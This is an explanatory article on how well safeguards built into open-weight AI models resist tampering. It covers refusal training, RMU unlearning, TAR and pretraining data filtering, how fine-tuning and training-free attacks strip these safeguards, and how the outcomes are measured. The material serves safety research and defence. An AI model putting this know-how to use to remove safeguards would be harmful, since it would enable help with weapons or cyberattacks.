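# Why some researchers expect AI model safeguards to become harder to protect against tampering

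## What tampering with a model's safeguards means and how resistance is measured

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from helping with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Developers build some safeguards into the model itself, and anyone with a copy of the model can try to remove them, which researchers call tampering. Some researchers expect tampering to become harder to prevent as models grow more capable, while others doubt it. Some of the disagreement is about what "harder" means, because there are at least five ways to measure how well a safeguard resists tampering, and a larger model can do better on one and worse on another.

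### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it processes text. The weights get their values in pretraining, when the developer's computers predict each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it, and adjust the weights after every batch to improve the predictions. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of data, using the same mathematics. A company can fine-tune its model to decline requests for help with a weapon, but anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune it for another purpose.

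With a closed-weight model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send text in and get text back. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them.

Much of what keeps a closed model safe is outside the model. The company can use filters to block dangerous questions and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and ban customers, because every request passes through its servers. A filter is a separate program, so a person who runs downloaded weights on a rented machine can choose not to start it, even if the developer supplied one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable, though still useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security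 burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly tell businesses that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take back a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which has more than three million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. Closing the download page would slow the model's spread but would not remove existing copies. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to withstand whatever tampering people attempt in the years after release, including by methods that nobody knew at the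 time of release.

### What counts as tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights, or its internal activity while it runs, to remove a safeguard. It differs from jailbreaking, in which a user finds a prompt that gets past a refusal without changing the model. Jailbreaking works on both open and closed models. Tampering also differs from theft, in which someone obtains weights that the owner meant to keep private. The defence against theft is computer security, but a thief who gets the weights can tamper with them just as someone who downloaded an open model can.

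Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, which slightly blurs the line between open and closed models. Several published demonstrations of tampering used these services. But the company still sees the data customers submit and can shut the service off.

Fine-tuning is the best-studied kind of tampering, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also counts direct edits to the weights, compression, merging one model with another, and several other methods. It therefore advises developers of open-weight models to assess a whole range of possible modified versions before release, whereas the developer of a closed model can assess the one system it will run. Ordinary fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken safeguards unintentionally.

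Safeguards inside the weights come in three main kinds. Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying ability in place. Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove a chosen body of knowledge or ability. Pretraining data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before the model is first trained, so the model is less likely to learn it. To get past refusal training, an attacker has to bring out an ability the model still has, whereas getting past filtering is closer to teaching the model something new.

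### Steps, tokens, computation, money

Tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes to undo a safeguard. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a defence can at most make the work onerous.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) puts the idea formally. Let θ₀ be the released weights and θₜ the weights after t updates of the attacker's fine-tuning. Let L be the loss on the attacker's data, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting that data. Choose a target ε. Then

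τ = the smallest t for which the expected value of L(θₜ) is at most ε,

and τ is infinite if the attack never gets there. A higher τ means a more resistant model.

This definition depends on two choices. The first is how much performance an attack must restore to count as successful. Many experiments require the protected model to do as well on the removed subject as a model of the same size that never had the protection. This standard is higher for larger models, because a large unprotected model performs better than a small one. But an attacker only needs a model good enough for their purpose, and a large model that has recovered half of its lost performance may already be more useful to them than a small one that has recovered fully.

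The value of τ also depends on the choice of attack. It is measured for one particular fine-tuning method, and a better attacker may find a method that takes less effort. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment with filtered pretraining data, that their own tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave after tampering. A published figure for resistance is therefore best read as an upper limit.

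The definition counts steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. Researchers decide how much text goes into each step. In the fine-tuning attacks of *Deep Ignorance*, a step covered up to 32,768 tokens. In the experiments of Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, it covered 262,144, eight times that maximum. The same number of steps therefore means different amounts of training in the two studies. Tokens are a better unit because they measure how much text the attacker has to run through the model, including repeats (the *Deep Ignorance* attacks went through their data twice).

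Computation is the number of arithmetic operations, usually in floating-point operations or FLOPs. There is a handy approximation for it:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters here means the number of weights. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight that training performs for each token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working backward to find out how to adjust each weight takes about four. The cost of training can then be calculated from the amount of computation, the rental price of the hardware, and how much of the hardware's capacity the training uses.

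*Deep Ignorance* illustrates all four measures. Its longest attacks on a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By the formula, that is about 12.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run costs about $50. The same attack can therefore seem difficult when measured in steps and easy when measured in dollars.

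The formula matches reported figures reasonably well. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned has about 3 billion parameters, and 5,000 of their training steps process 1.31 billion tokens. The formula gives 23.6 exaFLOPs for this, and they report that full recovery at that size takes at most 24. It is still a rule of thumb, and a defender can try to make training take more compute than it predicts. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) presents a defence that adds little compute to ordinary use of the model but disproportionately more to the backward pass of training, so an attacker needs more compute per token than the formula predicts. Counting operations also leaves out other work, such as finding the data and getting the set-up to run.

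### A larger model that is easier and harder to attack

In a hypothetical example, a developer removes knowledge of a dangerous subject from two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion. The small model relearns the subject from 100 million tokens, while the large one needs only 50 million.

Attacking the larger model takes half as many tokens, but each token passes through ten times as many weights. The attack takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ operations, or 0.6 exaFLOPs, on the small model and 6 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁷, or 3 exaFLOPs, on the large one, which is five times as much. The large model would take less computation to attack only if it could relearn from less than a tenth as much text as the small one.

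So for the same two models and the same attack, the larger model can be harder to protect when resistance is measured in tokens but not when it is measured in computation. When researchers compare models of different sizes, they also use a fifth measure, the attack's computation as a share of pretraining computation. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports its scaling results this way. Suppose the developer pretrained both invented models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common recipe for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation. The small model would have been pretrained on 20 billion tokens and the large one on 200 billion. The attack's share would be 0.5% for the small model and 0.025% for the large one, which is a twentieth as much.

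| Measure | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters | The larger model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (50,000 tokens each) | 2,000 | 1,000 | easier to attack |
| Tokens | 100 million | 50 million | easier to attack |
| Computation | 0.6 exaFLOPs | 3 exaFLOPs | harder to attack |
| Money (at $3.30 per exaFLOP) | about $2 | about $10 | harder to attack |
| Share of pretraining | 0.5% | 0.025% | easier to attack |

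The price per exaFLOP is roughly what Maiwald and colleagues use. The pattern is plausible. In one comparison in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens to relearn the filtered material, while a model one-ninth its size needed 0.13 million. By the formula, the larger model still needed about seven times as much computation to relearn it, but as a share of pretraining computation, this was less than a tenth of the smaller model's figure.

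The share can mislead because it depends on the amount of pretraining data as well as the size of the attack. Under the 20-token recipe, pretraining data grow in proportion to the model, so the share falls whenever the tokens needed for the attack grow more slowly than the model, even if the attack takes more tokens, computation and money. The share also depends on how many tokens per parameter the developer used. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the 550 billion used in pretraining, which came to some 80 per parameter. At 20 per parameter, the same attacks would have made up 0.22%. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model size on the same number of tokens, so the share in their experiments depends only on the number of tokens used in the attack.

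### Which measure matters to whom

An attacker doesn't pay for pretraining, so they have no reason to care about the share. The dollar cost can matter to them, but the sums in the table are so small that neither $2 nor $10 would deter anyone. A fivefold rise in cost matters only when the starting cost is large.

The expense of a fine-tuning attack falls mostly at the start. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, code and expertise to run more, and that a few thousand extra steps add very little to the cost. One person can also do this work for many others, because people share modified models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and anyone can download one of these at almost no cost.

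The number of tokens matters again when the right text is hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data may be more of a bottleneck than computation. The documents and test questions used in their experiment cost over $200,000 to produce and cover fairly harmless material, while text that taught someone to make a weapon might require rarer expertise. If they are right, a large model that relearns from half as much text is riskier to release, regardless of the computing cost. Computation is the better guide when the data are free, as they mostly are for the protein sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used. Casper and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

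Measuring an attack as a share of pretraining shows developers how strong a safeguard is relative to the size of the whole project. The share has a natural ceiling, because near 100% tampering saves the attacker nothing over training a model from scratch. It also helps with forecasts, since developers test a method on small models before committing to a large one, and a ratio is easier to apply across model sizes than a raw token count. But to decide whether to publish the weights, a developer needs to know whether the people it is worried about could carry out the attack, which depends on the absolute amount of money and data required. Removing a safeguard at 1% of the cost of pretraining would take a few dollars for a tiny model but $1 million for one that cost $100 million to pretrain.

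### Stand-ins for dangerous subjects

Nearly all of the experiments behind these numbers use a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for actual weapons knowledge. In a common version, researchers remove a model's medical knowledge while trying to keep its knowledge of biology, then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the medical knowledge.

One reason is that experiments on pretraining require many models trained from scratch, and those have to be small. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and say they lacked the resources to reach a scale at which dangerous abilities would appear. Even in medicine, their smaller models were too weak for multiple-choice questions to be informative, so they measured how well those models predicted the text of medical articles. The other reason is safety. A realistic test would need a body of text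 that teaches the dangerous subject and an answer key, and both would themselves be hazardous.

A proxy can be closer to the dangerous subject than medicine is. *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology adjacent to biological weapons, with each question harmless in itself. Each has four possible answers, so blind guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A model that knew nothing about the subject could therefore have appeared to know something, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and kept 868.

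A result in medicine shows that the method can work on a large and well-documented body of knowledge, but medical experiments can't settle whether it would also work for weapons. Medicine is a broad field, and Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their training text to suppress it. A dangerous specialty may be much smaller and mixed in with ordinary science. Casper and colleagues interpret existing work as showing that filtering out an entire scientific field makes for a more durable safeguard than filtering out a niche topic, so in this respect tests on medicine make the defence look stronger than it would be for weapons. They probably make it look weaker in another respect, because anyone can get millions of medical articles and the fine-tuning experiments never ran short of them.

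Benchmark scores also don't directly measure harm. Maiwald and colleagues, whose models handle viral proteins, warn that no benchmark yet translates a change in their measures into a change in biological risk. WMDP-Bio tests whether a model knows facts, but real misuse might also require reading images, using tools and working through a long task. A model could recover the facts without having those skills, or have the skills and look up the facts.

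These proxy experiments also use models too small to be dangerous. The largest language model has 6.9 billion parameters, and its makers concede that it is weaker than other open models of its size. Any claim about how resistance changes in models large enough to be dangerous is, for now, an extrapolation.

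## What the expectation claims and who holds it

Some people predict that tamperproofing will matter more as AI improves, and others predict that it will be harder to achieve. Neither prediction implies the other. Safeguards could matter more because models can do more harm, without becoming any easier to remove. They could also become very easy to remove from models too weak to help with anything dangerous, which would be little cause for concern.

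Published predictions that protecting AI model safeguards against tampering will become more important are easy to find. Fewer sources predict that it will become harder, and several statements that seem to predict this are about something else.

### Mattering more

In August 2024, WIRED covered TAR, a method of training open-weight models to resist tampering. Knight (2024) reported in *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI* that some experts thought tamperproofing could prove crucial as AI grows more powerful, but he did not report that anyone expected tamperproofing to become harder. If anything, the news was encouraging, since a research team thought it had found a way to make tampering more laborious.

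Casper and colleagues give the reasoning behind the prediction about importance. Companies with closed models have reported that their systems are approaching critical risk thresholds, and current estimates put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind. Open-weight models could therefore soon cross the same thresholds, which would make their safeguards more important even if the safeguards got no weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) cites outside data for a shorter lag of 4 to 8 months.

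*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, comes closer to a claim about difficulty. It warns that future models may be "both significantly more capable and harder to govern". But the warning is about governance, meaning release decisions, common standards and regulation. Open models could become harder to govern because more companies release them under fewer shared rules, even if each model resisted tampering better than the last.

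### Hard now

A description of how poorly safeguards work now isn't a forecast either. In its 2025 post on open-weight models, the UK AI Security Institute writes that people can undo current fine-tuning defences in minutes with a few dozen training examples. It also calls tamper-resistant fine-tuning a major frontier for future progress, which suggests it doesn't consider the problem hopeless. Elsewhere the institute observes that publishing a model's weights makes safeguards inside the model "much more difficult", but it is comparing open models with closed ones, not current models with future ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the present when it counts the effectiveness of tamper resistance among the gaps in the evidence on open-weight models.

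Stephen Casper (2025), in the November talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said it was hard to overstate how limited progress had been on defences that developers add after pretraining. The best of them usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, and a couple of hundred at most. He was still excited about progress he thought could come soon. He expected open-weight safety to remain something of an uphill battle, but he attributed this to poor disclosure rather than rising capability. Developers publish too little about the safeguards they use for anyone to connect those choices with later harm, and he expected the difficulty to last until they publish more.

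If these descriptions are right, attackers can already remove defences added after pretraining within minutes, so weakening those defences further would make little difference. The prediction that safeguards will become harder to protect matters more for methods that resist tampering for longer, chiefly pretraining data filtering, and for any better methods people invent.

A comparison of the present with the past can also be mistaken for a forecast. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times carried a May 2026 Financial Times report in which journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, told the journalists that this once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for an average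 one. That trend is real, but it is a trend in the ready-made software that attackers can download, which makes safeguards easier to remove from weak and strong models alike.

### Harder later

The same article also reports a concern similar to the prediction about difficulty. It says some policymakers and AI companies worry that safeguards "may become harder to enforce as open-source systems grow more powerful", but it doesn't name any of them. Their concern may be mostly about regulation rather than about building safeguards that last, since the article goes on to describe how modified copies make it harder for governments to regulate models at the point of development.

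Righetti, Lukosiute and Black expect safeguards on open biological AI models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, to become more fragile as AI coding agents improve. They made this prediction in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, but they speak for themselves and not for GovAI. The prediction concerns only improvements in the agents that help attackers, so it could hold even if the biological models stayed the same.

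The fullest statement of this expectation is *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a Substack essay that had appeared by early June 2026 and was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. It covers biological risk from both language models and biological models. The essayist finds the outlook for open-weight safeguards "quite grim" as a way of reducing that risk, but is much more tentative about whether larger models are harder to protect. The essayist gives reasons to suspect that they are, but concedes that nobody knows how the number of fine-tuning steps changes with model size, and knew of no published measurement of how any safeguard's tamper resistance changes with size. Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi, and Maiwald and colleagues have all published comparisons of models of different sizes, so evidence can now at least partly address the question.

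On nearly the same issue, Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly extensive filtering.

None of these writers cites a survey of researchers to support the prediction. The nearest thing to a collected expert judgement is a table in the UK AI Security Institute's post, which rates techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models on how well they work and how much more research they need. The ratings are the best guesses of the technical researchers on one team, and they don't cover whether protection gets harder as models improve. These sources show that some researchers expect tampering to become harder to prevent, but not whether most specialists agree.

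### The five premises

The essay contains five separate grounds for pessimism, though it doesn't set them out as a list. Written as premises, they are:

1. Larger models relearn faster. They have higher sample efficiency, meaning that they need less data to learn something, so an attacker may need less fine-tuning to bring back a removed ability.
2. Dangerous ability becomes harder to separate from the rest. A more capable model may be able to reconstruct what a filter removed from related material that the filter let through.
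3. AI helps attackers. Someone who lacks the engineering skill to retrain a model can increasingly get an AI agent to supply it.
4. Computing gets cheaper. The same attack costs less each year, and so does training a comparable model from scratch.
5. The required level of protection rises. A more capable model can help with worse harm, so a safeguard that was good enough for its predecessor may not be good enough for it.

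It helps to see where each premise enters the attacker's sums. Suppose an attack takes C units of computation at a price of p per unit, and that the attacker must also spend E on expertise and data. Let B be the most that any attacker the developer needs to stop would be willing to spend. On cost alone, the safeguard is adequate as long as

C × p + E > B.

Faster relearning and an ability to reconstruct missing knowledge would both reduce C, other things being equal, and could also reduce E if the right text is expensive. Cheaper computing reduces p, and AI assistance reduces E. These four premises are about feasibility, because they make it harder to keep the left-hand side large. Only the premise about rising stakes concerns the standard to be met. Rising stakes increase B, partly because an attacker who stands to gain more will spend more, and partly because a developer has to worry about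 rarer and better-funded attackers when the possible harm is greater.

If B rises while everything on the left stays the same, the developer's task becomes harder even though no safeguard has become weaker. Someone who believes that tamperproofing will matter more can therefore conclude that adequate tamperproofing will be harder to achieve, provided they also assume that defences won't improve quickly enough to keep up.

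But other things are not always equal. A larger model can relearn from less text and still take more computation to attack, so C can rise even if the premise about relearning is true.

The premises also differ in when they take effect. Faster relearning in larger models affects only future releases, because a model doesn't grow after a company publishes it. Cheaper computing and better AI assistants also weaken the safeguards on models already published, including those that were reasonably safe to publish at the time. A developer that released only small models would avoid the problems that come with size, but would still face cheaper computing and better AI assistants.

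The premise about separating dangerous abilities from the rest is the least clear-cut of the five and has two versions. The first is that a model might infer unsafe abilities from harmless data that a filter has approved, which Casper and colleagues regard as an unresolved question. The second is that in some subjects, such as attacking and defending computer networks, harmful and useful skills are so closely intertwined that a filter might have to remove both. The first version implies that filtering will stop working in more capable models, and the second implies that it will remove too much useful skill even where it works.

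To support the premise about AI assistance, the essayist compares making a tamper-resistant model to designing a clock so that someone with a toolkit can't make it strike a particular hour. A clockmaker knows more about clocks than the person tampering with one. The essayist argues that this advantage may be reversing with AI models, because AI companies are deliberately building systems that can do AI research, and retraining a model is a small piece of AI research.

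The expectation depends on whether tampering gets easier faster than defences improve, but none of the five premises covers what defenders will do. All five could be true while better defences still kept ahead. The essayist thinks this unlikely, because the whole AI industry is working to make training cheaper and more efficient while only a handful of safety teams, academics and non-profits work on tamper resistance. The essayist acknowledges in a footnote that this is an impression and not a formal estimate. The impression is plausible, but it is more about how much effort each side makes than how much that effort will achieve, and one good idea could make a large difference in a field this small.

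### The opposing positions

The team that developed TAR concluded that tamper resistance is a tractable problem, because TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in their tests, while earlier safeguards had failed after a few. This is the best-known optimistic claim, but it doesn't directly contradict the expectation, because a problem that is tractable today for models of a given size can still become harder as models grow.

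A second group hopes to make models resistant by controlling what they learn in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues accept that methods applied after pretraining have struggled, but argue that filtering the pretraining data builds in resistance that those methods lack. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, says that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added later. Even the essayist treats this as a reason not to rule out another large jump. Ethayarajh is less convinced by filtering because he worries that a model with no knowledge of dangerous material could be naive and fail to notice malicious use.

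It is also possible that the total resources needed to remove a safeguard grow faster than the model does, which would make the most capable models the best protected. The essayist considers this the main thing to find out. If so, developers should concentrate on protecting large models and give up on small ones, whose safeguards will be trivial to undo anyway.

Experience with closed models gives some support to the idea that protection can improve alongside capability. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report describes two models released six months apart, one of which took its experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of harmful request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested, and it warns against reading the report as a forecast. The figure shows that a determined developer can make jailbreak prompts much less effective, but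 it is weak evidence about protection against an attacker who can retrain the model.

Others doubt that so much should depend on tamper resistance, whether or not it becomes harder to achieve. Righetti and colleagues recommend verifying who gets access to the most powerful biological models, restricting new datasets on dangerous viruses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which a person needs to turn a design into an organism. Özcan and colleagues want the decision to publish weights to depend on demonstrated safety, so some models' weights would not be published at all. The essayist takes a fairly similar view and describes safeguards in the weights as a way to gain time for other defences. On that view, even if the expectation is entirely correct, a safeguard is still worth having if it lasts until the other defences are ready.

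## How well safeguards have withstood tampering so far

In tests by outsiders, the best safeguards added to a model's weights after pretraining have lasted a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Filtering the pretraining data has protected models for about 10,000 steps, although that figure comes from the team that did the filtering.

### Refusal training and RMU

In refusal training, a developer takes a finished model and adjusts its weights using harmful requests paired with refusals, until it refuses such requests. This corrects only what the model writes and doesn't penalise it for retaining the knowledge needed to answer, so a small change in behaviour is enough. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and others that describes the result as a "wrapper" on top of abilities that remain intact. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper quickly, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues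 (2026) write in *TamperBench* that a few harmful examples can be enough.

Unlearning is meant to remove the ability itself. One common method is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's internal representation, and the later layers work from those numbers. RMU trains the model on two bodies of text. On text about the unwanted subject, it pushes the representations toward a fixed random vector, so the later layers receive noise. On ordinary text, it keeps the representations close to what they were. If h(x) is the model's representation of a text x, h₀(x) is the original model's, and r is the random vector, RMU minimises

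‖h(x) − r‖² on the unwanted subject + α · ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on ordinary text,

where α determines how strongly the training protects ordinary abilities.

A model with noise in its representations of a subject answers questions on that subject little better than by guessing, but it may still retain the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues observe that methods applied after pretraining persistently struggle to change a model's internal knowledge deeply enough to stop fine-tuning from recovering it.

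### TAR and simulated attacks

In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), developers attack their own model during training and adjust it until the attacks fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. They fine-tune a copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, check how well the safeguard survived, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. They repeat this hundreds of times.

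The method has two levels, with the attacker's training inside the developer's. At the inner level, the simulated attacker changes the weights θ to bring back the unwanted ability, which produces the attacked weights A(θ). At the outer level, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(A(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here E is the average over a set of simulated attacks. L_TR is a loss that is low when the safeguard still works in the attacked copy. L_retain is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its representations of that text have barely changed. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping the model useful.

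To improve the starting weights θ, the developer has to know how a small change in them would alter the outcome of a 64-step attack. Calculating this exactly takes a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, A(θ) = θ + Δ, where Δ is the total change the attacker made. The developer works out what adjustment would improve the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, made a large difference. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. For weapons-related knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens, which eventually thwarted the simulated attacker at every step.

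They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using 28 fine-tuning attacks. Most lasted 1,000 steps and some lasted 5,000. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

| Safeguard | Other subjects, before attack | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
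| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 57.7 |
| TAR | 54.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |

On average, the attacks undid about two thirds of RMU's effect but only about a sixth of TAR's. TAR also kept scores in chemical security and cybersecurity close to guessing, but it lowered scores on other subjects by 12 points. It did less to protect refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests got through, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

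An average over 28 attacks makes a defence look better than it is, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that their defence, TAR, did not resist two of the 28, which used a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and trains only a small number of weights. They thought future work could easily fix this.

In their 2024 paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim that attackers cannot easily remove the safeguard even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they reduce this to hundreds of steps. They also no longer call tamper resistance tractable there, saying only that progress on it is possible.

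### What outside testers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several defences of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and cautioned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison with data filtering because it was expensive and delicate to apply, and because two outside teams, one of them Qi and colleagues, had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. Those teams also found that models with TAR wrote less fluently and lost abilities unrelated to the forbidden subject.

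TAR is one example of a wider gap between the resistance that papers report for their own defences and the resistance that other teams find. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When a different team attacks, the best result is several hundred steps. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because a team may reasonably stop attacking its own defence once its planned attacks have failed, while an outsider can keep changing the settings until something works.

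TamperBench builds this search for better settings into the test. Hossain and colleagues compared 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different defences already applied. They used nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some that could weaken a safeguard by accident. They tried 40 settings for each kind of tampering on each model, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

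They imposed that limit because an attack can make a model compliant by severely damaging its abilities. Without the limit, one model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may agree to help with anything, but its help isn't very useful.

Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that made them most harmful. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and the best defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by only 0.12. Even before any attack, the TAR model scored just 0.18 on a test of general ability, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers that weren't in the requested format.

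Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. Two of the defences badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities, and tampering still produced harmful answers. With four others, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

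Some defences worked against a weaker attacker. When the attack had at most 64 steps and only 2% of its data was harmful, the defence Booster with carefully tuned settings lowered one model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a variant of TAR brought the score below 0.82 on any model, even with tuned settings. A defence that works only against weaker attacks could still be useful to a company that runs its own fine-tuning service and can limit how much training customers do.

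Preliminary tests suggested that larger models have the same problem. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. All of these results concern safeguards that make a model refuse, because Hossain and colleagues did not test models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

### Tampering that involves no training

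A defence against fine-tuning may do little against other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM against attacks that needed fewer resources than fine-tuning and no further training. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Across the models and sets of harmful requests they tried, the attackers' success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

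TAR held up better than SEAM. On one set of requests, the most effective single method succeeded 26% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter model with TAR and 73% against the same model with SEAM. Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to knowledge that both defences leave in place. They then included resistance to one of the new methods in the training. Adding this to an existing defence lowered success rates by 10% to 20%, an improvement too small to change the overall result.

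*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because a model is only as resistant as the easiest successful attack allows. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with much less effort than fine-tuning takes. If one of these methods works, it makes little difference whether fine-tuning would have taken 50 steps or 5,000.

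### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

Filtering pretraining data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, at least in principle, because the model learns much less of that knowledge to begin with. The documents to remove are hard to find among hundreds of millions. *Deep Ignorance* describes a two-stage filter, in which a check that uses little compute sends doubtful documents on to a more careful one.

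The team began with a list of keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted biology. A program searched every training document for these keywords, and about 92% of documents passed without further review. A document with two or more keywords could go on to a classifier, a small model the team had trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the language model.

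The team built two filters from these stages. The strong filter used keywords alone and removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. The team designed both to remove too much rather than too little. Other filters, such as Rathi and Radford's, work on individual tokens instead of whole documents.

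O'Brien and colleagues then trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For comparison, they protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which an earlier comparison had found to be the most tamper-resistant method available. Like RMU, circuit breaking alters the model's representations of the unwanted subject, but it pushes them at right angles to the originals, while RMU pushes them toward a random vector. The team also tried a version that disturbed the model's internal activity during training to bring out hidden abilities and suppress them.

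Before tampering, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking. Circuit breaking lowered the model's scores slightly more on multiple-choice questions about the unwanted subject. Filtering lowered them slightly more, to the level of chance, when the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

The difference appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on text about the unwanted subject. They ran four attacks on each model, each lasting up to about 10,000 steps and taking about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, which is the basis for the claim of a more than tenfold advantage over later defences.

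Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the unwanted subject showed the difference even more clearly. It quickly disabled circuit breaking without teaching the model any dangerous biology, so the model must have had the knowledge all along. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. They note that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests miss.

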